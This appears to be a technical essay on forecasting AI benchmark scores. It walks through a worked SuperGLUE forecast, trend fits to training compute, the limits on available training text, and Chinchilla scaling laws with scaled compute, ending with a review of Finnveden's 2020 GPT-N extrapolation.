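compared with uncorrelated inputs that have the same spread. For the three models above, r is 0.81 and the factor is 1.7. At a correlation of 0.9 it is 2.3, and at 0.99 it is 7.1. Developers who build larger models usually collect more text for them too, so a longer list of record-setting models may not help much.

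Inaccurate coefficients barely affect the forecast when both inputs keep growing in the same proportion as before, because an overestimate for one offsets an underestimate for the other. These errors stop offsetting each other when the proportion changes, as it did with GPT-3, which had 16 times the parameters of T5-11B and slightly less text.

The best remedy is an experiment that changes one input at a time. Raffel and colleagues started from a model that scored 71.4% and tried different ways of using four times as much computation. A model four times larger scored 78.0%, and the original model scored 74.6% when it processed four times as much text in each training step. These gains come to 0.59 logits per tenfold increase in size and 0.28 per tenfold increase in text processed.

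The 0.59 is close to the T5 line's slope of 0.67, which makes that slope more believable. The 0.28 also measures something more useful than gigabytes on disk, which don't show how much of each source a model trained on. GPT-3, for example, trained on less than half of its filtered web pages but went through Wikipedia more than three times.

In training, T5-11B processed about 1 trillion tokens and GPT-3 processed 300 billion. GPT-3's larger size adds 0.71 to T5-11B's 2.08 logits, and its smaller amount of training text subtracts 0.14, which gives a forecast of 2.64 logits, or 93.4%. This assumes that effects measured on a model with 220 million parameters hold for one 800 times larger.

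### Including or leaving out GPT-3's score

All the forecasts so far use GPT-3's size but leave out its SuperGLUE score. That score was about 72%, roughly 3 points above fine-tuned BERT-large, which has about 1/500 as many parameters.

Adding GPT-3 to the five T5 models cuts the slope from 0.67 to 0.15 logits per tenfold increase in parameters, which lowers the forecast for 175 billion parameters from 95.2% to about 84%. Adding it to the two-input regression also gives about 84%. Both are too low to be right as forecasts of the record, because T5-11B had already scored 89% and a later entry can't lower the record.

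The error comes from mixing T5's fine-tuned scores with GPT-3's few-shot score. Because the models were prepared differently, the regression wrongly estimates that size has almost no effect.

One possible correction is an extra term for few-shot scores, but with a single few-shot model, that term absorbs the whole gap of about 2 logits. GPT-3's score then has no influence on the forecast, which returns to 95.2%. A better option is to fit a separate line for few-shot scores, which is feasible because Brown and colleagues trained eight model sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on the same number of tokens.

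Leaving out GPT-3's score is the right choice for this target, but the 95.2% forecast then assumes that someone has trained a model of GPT-3's size the way T5 was trained, fine-tuned it on the tasks, and submitted it.

### What happened

The record on 1 January 2021 was probably 89.9%. *DeBERTa* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports that Microsoft's model of the same name reached that score on 29 December 2020 and was the first to pass the human baseline of 89.8%.

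Press accounts leave some doubt about the date. Endicott, in *Microsoft's neural language AI model surpasses human performance in SuperGLUE test*, says Google passed humans first, on 5 January, when its T5 + Meena entry scored 90.2%. A DeBERTa ensemble reached 90.3% the next day. VentureBeat's *AI models from Microsoft and Google already surpass human performance* also places both companies' results in early January. If DeBERTa's 89.9% was not yet public on New Year's Day, the record was still T5-11B's 89.3%.

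The table compares the forecasts with 89.9% and adds two that use no inputs. One assumes that the score stays at T5-11B's 89.3%. The other draws a straight line, in logits, through 71.5% in May 2019 and 89.3% in August 2020, and extends it to January 2021.

| Method | Forecast | Error, points |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 89.3 | −0.6 |
| Direct extrapolation of the record | 92.6 | +2.7 |
| T5 line | 95.2 | +5.3 |
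| T5's latest gain continued | 92.8 | +2.9 |
| T5 line with a ceiling of 91.45% | 90.8 | +0.9 |
| Size and text, seven fine-tuned models | 95.2 | +5.3 |
| Size and text, best model from each project | 86.9 | −3.0 |
| Size and text, from the T5 experiments | 93.4 | +3.5 |
| T5 line with GPT-3's score included | about 84 | −6 |

Assuming no change did best, and the literal version of the 2020 proposal, with two inputs and seven models, did worse than extending the record. One date on one benchmark is a very small test, and a short horizon near the top of the scale favours a forecast of no change. Still, the forecast errors matter more than they may appear to, because a model at 95.2% makes fewer than half as many mistakes as one at 89.9%.

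The whole error came from predicting the score from the inputs, not from forecasting model size. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report*, published in March 2021, still calls GPT-3 the largest known dense (not sparse) language model.

### A record from a much smaller model

DeBERTa has 1.5 billion parameters, making it about 117 times smaller than GPT-3 and 7 times smaller than T5-11B. Its training set was 160 GB of text, about a fifth the size of C4. T5 + Meena, which briefly held the record in January, did use the 11-billion-parameter T5, together with Google's chatbot model Meena.

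The T5 line gives 83.5% for a model of DeBERTa's size, so DeBERTa beat it by more than 6 points. DeBERTa's score is almost exactly what the line gives for 11 billion parameters. A forecaster who had used the size of the largest *fine-tuned* model as the input would therefore have predicted 90.0% and been almost exactly right. This would have been partly luck, because the record-holder was much smaller than the forecast assumed and scored well above the line for its size.

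Better methods made up the difference. DeBERTa gives each word one vector for its content and another for its position, and compares words using both. A version similar in size to RoBERTa-large, trained on half as much text, scored 86.8% on RACE, a set of reading-comprehension exams, compared with RoBERTa's 83.2%. For the SuperGLUE entry, He and colleagues also added small disturbances to the word vectors during fine-tuning so that the model would learn to give stable answers.

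Size still mattered within the DeBERTa family, and He et al. credit the larger version with passing the human baseline. But no one could have predicted from the proposal's two inputs that a new design would make 1.5 billion parameters as useful as 11 billion had been a year earlier.

The T5 paper had already shown that better methods can raise scores without a larger model or more training. Raffel and colleagues trained their baseline on about 30 times more text, which raised its SuperGLUE score on held-out development questions from 71.4% to 73.9%. T5-Base, which has the same size and amount of training as this longer-trained baseline but uses improved methods, scored 75.6%. The changes in method added 1.7 points, about two thirds of the gain from the extra text.

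## Projecting model size, dataset size and compute

The SuperGLUE forecast covered only four months, a short enough period to assume that the largest model and dataset would stay the same. Forecasting a year or more ahead requires forecasting the inputs too. The usual source is *Data on AI Models*, a public database from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI that records the size, training data and compute of more than 3,000 models.

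### Fitting a line to the logarithm

AI inputs have tended to grow by a constant factor each year, which gives a straight line on a logarithmic scale. For compute, the forecaster fits

log₁₀(C) = a + b·t

where t is the date in years. The slope b is the number of tenfold increases per year, so a slope of 0.7 means that compute grows 5x a year.

The least-squares fit should use the logarithms. If the software fits an exponential curve to the raw numbers instead, a 10% error on a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP outweighs a tenfold error on one trained with 10²⁴, and a few very large recent models mostly determine the curve.

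The forecaster also has to choose which models to include. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, which uses data up to May 2024, found quite different rates for different groups:

| Models | Period | Growth in compute per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010–2024 | 4.1x | 3.7x to 4.6x |
| Ten largest at any time | 2010–2024 | 5.3x | 4.9x to 5.7x |
| Ten largest at any time | 2018–2024 | 4.2x | 3.6x to 4.9x |
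| Notable language models | 2017–2024 | 9.5x | 7.4x to 12.2x |
| Ten largest language models | 2020–2024 | 5.0x | 3.1x to 7.3x |
| OpenAI's five flagship GPT models | 2018–2023 | 10.9x | 4.0x to 62.6x |

A model is notable if, for example, it set a benchmark record, drew over 1,000 citations or had many users. The compute used for notable language models grew fast because they started small and caught up with the largest AI systems of any kind around 2020. Growth of 9.5x a year multiplies compute by about 90 over two years, compared with 25 for growth of 5x a year.

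To project the compute of the largest model on a future date, a forecaster needs to fit a trend to the largest past models, because a trend fitted to all notable models gives the compute of a typical notable model.

### How one early model can tilt the line

The most direct approach is to fit only record-setters, the models with more training compute than any before them. That leaves very few points. Epoch AI's estimates up to September 2025 include 11 such language models from GPT-3 onwards, leaving out one doubtful entry:

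| Model | Date | Training compute, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | August 2021 | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | October 2021 | 8.6 × 10²³ |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | December 2021 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Minerva | June 2022 | 2.7 × 10²⁴ |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 2.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ |
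| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ |

The least-squares line is

log₁₀(C) = 22.777 + 0.712 × (year − 2020)

which is growth of 5.2x a year, with a 90% interval of 4.2x to 6.3x. GPT-3 had 2.7 times as much compute as the line gives for its date. Because it is also the earliest point, it lifts the left end of the line and makes it flatter. Without GPT-3, the growth rate is 6.0x.

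The doubtful entry is FLAN 137B, a Google model from September 2021, listed at 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Google made FLAN by fine-tuning an early version of its LaMDA model, yet LaMDA's entry is less than a fifth as large, so at least one of the figures is probably wrong. Including FLAN lowers the growth rate to 4.8x, partly because two later models, Megatron-Turing NLG and ERNIE 3.0 Titan, then no longer count as records.

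Epoch AI had the same trouble with AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems from 2017. Compute in the largest models seemed to have grown 3.3x a year since 2018 with them included, and 4.2x without them. In the newer data, both systems are listed at less than 10²¹ FLOP, well below the figure for a Google translation model from 2016. Much of the problem may therefore have come from poor early estimates of their compute.

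Bootstrapping shows how much a fit depends on a few points. The forecaster draws a new list of models at random from the original one, allowing repeats, so some models are left out. The forecaster refits the line to about a thousand of these lists and takes the middle 90% of the slopes as the interval. With 11 records, GPT-3 is missing from about 35% of the lists, and those lists tend to give steeper lines. Resampling all the models and picking out the records again each time is better, because it also brings back records that an outlier had hidden.

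Bootstrapping gave the very wide interval for the five flagship GPT models in the first table. A simple way to get a more stable fit is to use the ten largest models at any time instead of only the largest. Epoch AI tried every cut-off from the top 5 to the top 20 and always got a rate between 5.1x and 5.5x for 2010 to 2024.

### A projection to January 2027

In a quick back-test, a line fitted to the nine records up to December 2023 forecasts 4.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP for July 2025. Grok 4, released that month, was trained with an estimated 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the forecast was only 20% too low.

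For 1 January 2027, the line through all 11 records gives 22.777 + 0.712 × 7 = 27.76, or about 5.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The standard error for a new point is

s × √(1 + 1/n + (t − t̄)²/S)

Here s is the scatter around the line (0.235), n is the number of models (11), t̄ is their average date (late 2022), and S is the sum of the squared differences between their dates and that average (24.5). The standard error is 0.31. A 90% interval extends 1.83 standard errors either way, a factor of 3.7, so it runs from 1.5 × 10²⁷ to 2.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

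Even this interval is too narrow, because it doesn't account for errors in the compute estimates, dependence between successive records, or the possibility that the trend will change.

Training compute may already have fallen below the trend line. The line projects a run of 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP for July 2026. In a summary of its findings from that month or later, Epoch AI still named Grok 4 as the largest known training run, with a fifth of that compute. Either growth has slowed or developers have not disclosed their larger runs.

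The largest known data centre could handle a training run of the projected size, 5.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts that data centre's capacity at the equivalent of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and training achieves 40% of that rate, the run would take the whole site nearly four months.

Compute can be split into three parts. Epoch AI estimates that, since 2018, chip speed has grown 1.41x a year, the number of chips per training run 1.69x, and training time 1.53x. Training time can't keep growing, because a run that takes too long produces an outdated model. Epoch AI puts the longest worthwhile run at about nine months and expects developers to reach that limit around 2027. Among frontier language models, training time has grown 1.4x a year since 2020. If it stopped growing and nothing else changed,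 compute growth of 5x a year would fall to about 3.6x.

### Growth in parameters and training text

*Trends in AI* gives a growth rate for compute but not for parameters or text. A separate Epoch AI analysis, based on models released up to August 2025, gives a growth rate of 3.7x a year for text. The market-research firm Omdia estimates that the parameter counts of frontier models have grown by only about 5% a year since 2021, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI model growth slows as smaller systems gain momentum* (2026).

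That is a sharp change from the early GPT models. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Erdil (2024) traces their growth from 117 million parameters to 1.8 trillion (an unofficial figure for GPT-4). The last two rows of the table are yearly averages calculated from his numbers.

| Input | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, frontier language models | 5x | 2020 to 2026 |
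| Training text, language models | 3.7x | 2010 to 2025 |
| Parameters, frontier models | 1.05x | 2021 to 2026 |
| *History:* parameters, GPT-1 to GPT-3 | 39x | 2018 to 2020 |
| *History:* parameters, GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 2.3x | 2020 to 2023 |

Since compute is about 6 × N × D, growth of 5x in compute and 3.7x in text would imply growth of 1.35x in parameters, not 1.05x. The rates don't match partly because they cover different groups of models and different periods. Also, Our World in Data's (2026) measure of dataset size counts each piece of data once, however often it is repeated, while D in the formula is the number of tokens processed in training. Epoch AI lists GPT-3's dataset at about 370 billion tokens, but OpenAI trained the model on 300 billion.

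### Why size stopped being a good guide

Parameter count is a reasonable guide to ability only if developers train their models on similar amounts of text. DeepMind's Gopher, from December 2021, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text. Four months later, DeepMind presented Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and took slightly less compute to train. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, more than 7 points above Gopher, according to *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), whereas a forecast from parameter count alone would have ranked Gopher higher.

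Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter. This ratio was close to compute-optimal, meaning it gave about the lowest loss possible for the compute used. Developers have since used far more tokens per parameter, because a smaller model is cheaper to serve to users.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens of text | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher (2021) | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1 |
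| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 3.1-405B (2024) | 405 billion | 16 trillion | 40 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (2024) | 72 billion | 18 trillion | 250 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (2024) | 32 billion | 18 trillion | 560 |

Qwen2.5-32B is 17 times smaller than Google's PaLM from 2022, yet Alibaba used about 40% more compute to train it.

Many large models also have two sizes because they use a mixture-of-experts design. Such a model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. Its total size counts every parameter, and its active size counts only those used for one token. Mistral Large 4 has 1.05 trillion parameters in total and 49 billion active ones. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion and 22 billion.

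The compute formula uses the active size. Alibaba trained Qwen3-235B-A22B on 36 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × 22 billion × 36 trillion = 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the same as Epoch AI's estimate. Using the total size would give a figure more than ten times too high. But active size alone is a poor guide to ability, because the experts not active on a given token also store what the model has learned. Mixing older models with mixture-of-experts models in one size trend gives a meaningless slope, whether the forecaster uses active or total size.

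### GPT-5 and the limits of training compute

Training compute depends on both model size and the amount of training text, so it remained useful for forecasting for longer. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, released that February. Each earlier GPT generation had used about 100 times more compute than the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, that trend would have put GPT-5 at 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training, the main training run on text.

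Epoch AI attributes this to post-training. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. New methods for training "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before they answer, then made extra post-training very effective. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these methods let developers cut pre-training compute about tenfold without losing performance. Applying them to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more experiments and time, so OpenAI, under pressure from competitors, used a smaller model.

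The same article notes that most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. Over that period, the compute of the largest runs would have grown 56-fold at 5x a year. If each tenfold increase in compute adds one logit, a 56-fold increase raises a score from 50% to 85%, but a threefold increase raises it only to 62%. A forecaster who used the largest run's compute as the input would have attributed to compute a gain that mostly came from better methods.

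Epoch AI expected this to be temporary and thought GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 but has not disclosed the model's size, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*. Outsiders therefore can't use the formula to check whether it took more compute.

### How much text is left

In June 2024, Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* estimated the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens. It projected that language models would use all of it between 2026 and 2032, or sooner if developers trained small models on very large datasets. The underlying paper, *Will we run out of data?* (2022), also estimates that the indexed web contains 400 trillion tokens. It calculates that training a compute-optimal model on that much text would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The trend line through the record-setting models reaches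 this level in spring 2028.

The text trend reaches the limit sooner. If the largest dataset grew 3.7x a year from the 36 trillion tokens of Qwen3-235B-A22B in April 2025, it would reach 300 trillion around December 2026. Epoch AI lists one larger dataset, 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. That is more than six times the figure for gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released the same day, so it is a poor basis for a trend.

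Developers can also train on the same text several times. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters to find out what repeated text is worth. Up to four passes, it was almost as good as new text. With more passes, the benefit shrank towards zero. Their formula for the equivalent amount of new text is

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

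where U is the amount of distinct text, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15.4.

| Passes over the text | Worth, in passes over new text |
|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.6 |
| 40 | 15.2 |
| Unlimited | 16.4 |

If the formula holds at much larger scales, four passes over all public text would add about one year of growth at 3.7x per year, and unlimited repetition would add only about two.

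Newer work suggests that this limit depends on the training method. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, penalised large parameter values about 30 times more strongly than usual, which stopped the models from overfitting to repeated text. They estimated that also combining the predictions of several models would let them match their baseline with about a fifth of the text. Their main experiments used only 200 million tokens, though, so the saving may be quite different for a frontier model.

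Synthetic data, meaning text written by AI models, is another way around the limit. Moonshot AI's technical report on its Kimi K2 model (2025) compares training for ten passes over a set of texts with training for one pass over ten reworded versions. The model scored 28.9% with the reworded text on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, against 23.8% with repetition. This is a single comparison by the developer, and rewording adds no new facts. Rewording also makes dataset size harder to define, since a developer can produce any number of tokens from the same source. Epoch AI raises a similar problem for compute, since it isn't clear whether the compute of a large model should count towards the total for a small model trained on its text.

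### When developers disclose nothing

For closed models, a forecaster can use outside estimates of their compute. Epoch AI labels its estimates "confident" if they should be within a factor of 3 of the truth, "likely" if within a factor of 10, and "speculative" if within a factor of 30. If each tenfold increase in compute raises the score by one logit and the true score is 50%, overestimating compute by these factors gives forecasts of 62%, 73% and 81%. Speculative estimates are therefore of little use for forecasting a single model's score.

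Size estimates have similar problems. The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate* reports that Epoch AI puts GPT-4o at about 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at about 400 billion. Alan D. Thompson, who keeps a public table of model sizes, quotes Epoch AI's caveat that a similar estimate for OpenAI's o1 could easily be off by a factor of 2.

The forecaster should also check the method behind each estimate. When a developer gives too little information, Epoch AI sometimes infers a language model's compute from its benchmark scores. Using such an estimate to predict benchmark scores is circular and makes the link between compute and scores look tighter than it is.

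A second option is to use only open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and count. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* compares their total and active sizes, and many of their developers also publish the number of training tokens. But open-weight models have mostly been smaller. Llama 3.1-405B, which used the most training compute of any open-weight model in Epoch AI's data, used about a thirteenth as much as Grok 4. The resulting forecast is for the best open-weight model, so the forecaster has to add an estimate of how far it trails the best closed one. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* puts the lag at under a year even for open models small enough to run on a personal computer.

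Spending is a third substitute. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an analysis from November 2026 in which compute spending grows 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI. Epoch AI also finds that the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.49x a year, so these rates imply that total compute grows 6.0x and 4.5x a year. But that total includes serving users and running experiments, and experiments took most of OpenAI's compute in 2024. Compute for final training runs could therefore grow much faster or slower than the total.

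Pimpale and colleagues used release date, the only input that every developer discloses. It may well be the best input for forecasting the top score if there is no reason to expect the growth of compute to change. But the possible slowdown since Grok 4 and the limit on training time expected around 2027 are both reasons to expect a change.

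## Going from size and data through loss to a score

A forecaster can convert projected model and dataset sizes into a score in two steps. A scaling law predicts the loss from the two sizes, and a link function converts the loss into a score. The SuperGLUE forecast skipped the loss step. It also had trouble accounting for dataset size because all five T5 models were trained on the same text. Scaling laws largely avoid this problem because researchers fit them to hundreds of training runs in which model size and dataset size vary separately.

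### The formula

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, the DeepMind team behind Chinchilla. They trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other five letters are constants.

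E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. After "she put the book on the", both "table" and "shelf" are reasonable guesses. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. These two terms add up to the reducible loss, which a developer can lower by building a larger model or using more text.

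With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues printed, E is 1.69 and

reducible loss = 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the size term is 0.06 and the text term is 0.25. Most of its reducible loss therefore came from too little text. Doubling the text would have lowered the loss by 0.044 and doubling the size by 0.013, although either would have doubled the training compute.

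### Corrected constants

These constants are wrong enough to matter. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the fit. They didn't have the original data, so they reconstructed 245 training runs from a chart in the original paper, reading each run's loss from the colour of its dot. They left out five runs that used very little text for the size of the model and refitted the formula to the other 240.

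They found that Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which makes the text term about 13% too large for a typical dataset of 100 billion tokens. The fitting software had also stopped before it found the best values, as Hoffmann and colleagues later confirmed. The early stop explains why they reported error ranges so narrow that getting them would have required about 600,000 training runs.

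| Constants | E | A | α | B | β | GPT-3's size term | GPT-3's text term | GPT-3's total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As printed in 2022 | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| Same fit, unrounded | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 1.98 |
| Refitted in 2024 | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 2.01 |

The total loss barely changes, but the reducible part falls from 0.31 to 0.19. Extra text would still have helped GPT-3 more than extra parameters, but by a smaller margin. The new constants are uncertain too. The standard error of E is 0.03, about a sixth of GPT-3's reducible loss, and the standard error of B is more than half of B.

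The constants also depend on which models the researchers train. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fits the same formula to models trained on Wikipedia. A was 4.26 million in a set of runs where the amount of text and model size rose together, and 239 in a set where they varied separately. This is the collinearity problem from the SuperGLUE regression, and a scaling law avoids it only if the training runs cover a wide range of tokens per parameter.

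Very short training runs also cause problems. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) fits a different formula to the reconstructed Chinchilla data and leaves out the runs trained on the least text, because those runs don't yet follow a power law.

### Scaled compute

Training compute is an imperfect single input for a forecast, because two models with the same compute can have quite different losses if one developer divided it badly between model size and training text. Pimpale and colleagues therefore use scaled compute, the least compute needed to reach the model's loss.

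To calculate it, first find the best division between size and text. Because compute is 6 × N × D, adding 1% to N costs as much as adding 1% to D. At the best division, the two must also lower the loss by the same amount. Otherwise the developer could reach a lower loss for the same money by moving compute from one to the other. Adding 1% to N lowers the size term by about α% of its value, and adding 1% to D lowers the text term by about β% of its value. So at the best division

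α × size term = β × text term

If R is the model's reducible loss, the size term must then be Rβ/(α + β) and the text term Rα/(α + β). Solving these for N and D gives

N = [A(α + β)/(βR)]^(1/α)

D = [B(α + β)/(αR)]^(1/β)

and scaled compute is 6 × N × D for these values. (The appendix by Pimpale and colleagues prints the outer exponents on the denominators only, but they have to cover the whole fraction.)

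The table applies this to five models, using the refitted constants.

| Model | Compute (6ND), FLOP | Reducible loss | Cheapest model with the same loss | Scaled compute, FLOP | Scaled ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.15 × 10²³ | 0.191 | 41 billion parameters, 0.8 trillion tokens | 1.9 × 10²³ | 61% |
| Gopher | 5.0 × 10²³ | 0.182 | 47 billion, 0.9 trillion | 2.5 × 10²³ | 50% |
| Chinchilla | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.157 | 73 billion, 1.3 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 100% |
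| PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 0.133 | 116 billion, 2.1 trillion | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 0.137 | 108 billion, 2.0 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 37% |

Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute budget as Gopher (5.76 × 10²³ FLOP for Gopher, by a more exact count), but Chinchilla's scaled compute is more than twice as high, which fits its better benchmark results. GPT-3, Gopher and PaLM have less scaled compute than actual compute because they are too large for the amount of text they were trained on. The reduction is even larger for Qwen2.5-32B because it is small for its 18 trillion training tokens.

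GPT-3's scaled compute also depends on the choice of constants. It is 1.06 × 10²³ FLOP with the printed constants, about a third of the actual figure, compared with 61% with the refitted ones. With the printed constants, the equivalent model that needs the least compute would have 15 billion parameters and 79 tokens per parameter. That is far above Chinchilla's ratio of 20, which agrees with two other methods Hoffmann and colleagues used to find the best division of compute between parameters and tokens. The refitted constants also give about 20, so they are the better choice.

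Scaled compute corrects only for how compute is divided between model size and training text. It leaves out post-training and treats all text and training methods as equally good, so the table puts PaLM, from 2022, slightly ahead of Qwen2.5-32B, from 2024. Applying the formula to PaLM is also a large extrapolation, because PaLM has 34 times as many parameters as the largest model in the original experiments.

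### From a loss to a score

The second step needs a link function from loss to score. Researchers usually fit it as a function of the logarithm of the loss because, under a scaling law, the logarithm of the reducible loss falls nearly linearly with the logarithm of compute.

Before fitting a sigmoid, the forecaster should rescale the scores so that the guessing rate counts as zero:

rescaled score = (score − guessing rate)/(maximum − guessing rate)

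Gopher and Chinchilla illustrate the whole chain well because DeepMind trained both on nearly the same mixture of text. On MMLU, a four-option exam, Gopher scored about 60% and Chinchilla 67.5%. Rescaled so that random guessing is 0% and the maximum is 100%, their scores are 47% and 57%, or −0.13 and 0.27 in logits. Suppose a developer then uses ten times Chinchilla's compute and increases parameters and tokens by the same factor, to 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens.

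| | Printed constants | Refitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher's reducible loss | 0.303 | 0.182 |
| Chinchilla's reducible loss | 0.247 | 0.157 |
| Logits gained each time reducible loss halves | 1.35 | 1.83 |
| New model's reducible loss | 0.175 | 0.104 |
| New model's forecast score on MMLU | 79% | 85% |

The forecasts differ by six points, even though they use the same models, scores and form of link function. A line through two data points also leaves no other data to check the fit, so a real forecast needs many more models.

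### Finnveden's 2020 forecast

The earliest detailed forecast of this kind is a forum post from December 2020, *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (Finnveden, 2020). It uses the few-shot results of the eight sizes of GPT-3 that Brown and colleagues had trained, in 11 task categories including translation, question answering, reading comprehension, arithmetic and SuperGLUE.

He plotted the scores against each model's measured loss, which reflects both its size and the amount of text it trained on, instead of against size alone. All eight models had trained on 300 billion tokens. According to the scaling law of the time, that was barely enough for the largest model but far more than the small ones needed, so the small ones were unusually good for their size. A line fitted to scores against size would therefore have underestimated how much a larger model with enough text would gain.

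This works only if two models with the same loss get about the same scores, even when one is small and trained on a lot of text and the other is large and trained on little. Finnveden called this the crucial assumption of his method and was happy to make it, though he didn't test it. Later researchers tested the link between loss and scores in controlled experiments.

He rescaled every score so that 0% was the score from guessing, either at random or by always giving the most common answer. Where a human score existed, he set the maximum about 5% above it. On a two-option test where humans score 90%, the maximum would be 95%, and a model that scored 68% would have a rescaled score of 40%.

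His guess about the maximum matters most for scores close to it. On the same test, a model that scored 90% would have a rescaled score of 89%, or 2.1 logits. If the true maximum were 100%, these figures would be 80% and 1.4 logits. For translation, which has its own scoring scale, he had no good data and guessed a maximum of 55.

Finnveden then averaged the categories, giving each the same weight. Brown and colleagues had averaged the individual benchmarks, ten of which tested arithmetic. Since arithmetic scores rose suddenly in the largest models, their overall average seemed to rise faster among those models. Most of that acceleration disappeared in Finnveden's average. But his weights are arbitrary too, because a single set of word analogies counts as much as all eight SuperGLUE tasks.

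Scores in most categories rose at similar, fairly steady rates as the models grew. Scores on arithmetic and unscrambling words stayed flat in the small models and then rose quickly. Scores on ANLI, whose questions people wrote to fool language models, had barely started to rise at GPT-3's full size.

Finnveden expected every category to follow an S-curve eventually, but eight noisy points don't show where a curve will bend, so he fitted both straight lines and sigmoids. He thought the lines would probably be too optimistic above 90%. He preferred the sigmoids as a central guess, though he suspected they were more likely to be too low than too high. He left ANLI, arithmetic and unscrambling out of the separate straight-line forecasts, and ANLI out of the sigmoid ones.

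To find out how much compute each future loss would take, he used a scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had published earlier in 2020. His conclusions concern the point at which a model comes close to the maximum across these benchmarks:

| Increase over GPT-3's compute | Cost at 2020 prices | Finnveden's view |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | not given | He would be somewhat surprised if this were enough |
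| About 1,000 times | about $1 billion | The least it would take |
| 10,000 times | not given | It might be enough |
| 100,000 to 1 million times | $100 billion to $1 trillion | More likely than not to be enough |

He thought better methods, after allowing for any shortage of text, would cut the last cost to between $10 billion and $100 billion, and that cheaper hardware over the following five to ten years would cut it to between $1 billion and $10 billion. He gave no date for reaching the maximum because he forecast scores from compute and did not forecast when developers would spend that much.

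### Checking the forecast against PaLM and GPT-4

The first check came in April 2022, when Google presented PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens. *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022) added PaLM's scores to Finnveden's earlier chart without refitting the sigmoids. PaLM scored above the trend on SuperGLUE and matched it on common-sense reasoning and reading. It scored below the trend on question answering, on filling in or completing passages, and on working out what a pronoun refers to. Its ANLI score improved a lot, as a sigmoid would suggest. Its average score was right on the trend.

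That is a good result for curves fitted to eight much smaller or older models, but Finnveden gave several reasons for caution. Two years of better methods should have put PaLM above the trend, so the fact that PaLM's score matched the trend may mean the forecast for compute alone was too high. The average also depends on his arbitrary weights, and errors in opposite directions cancelled out.

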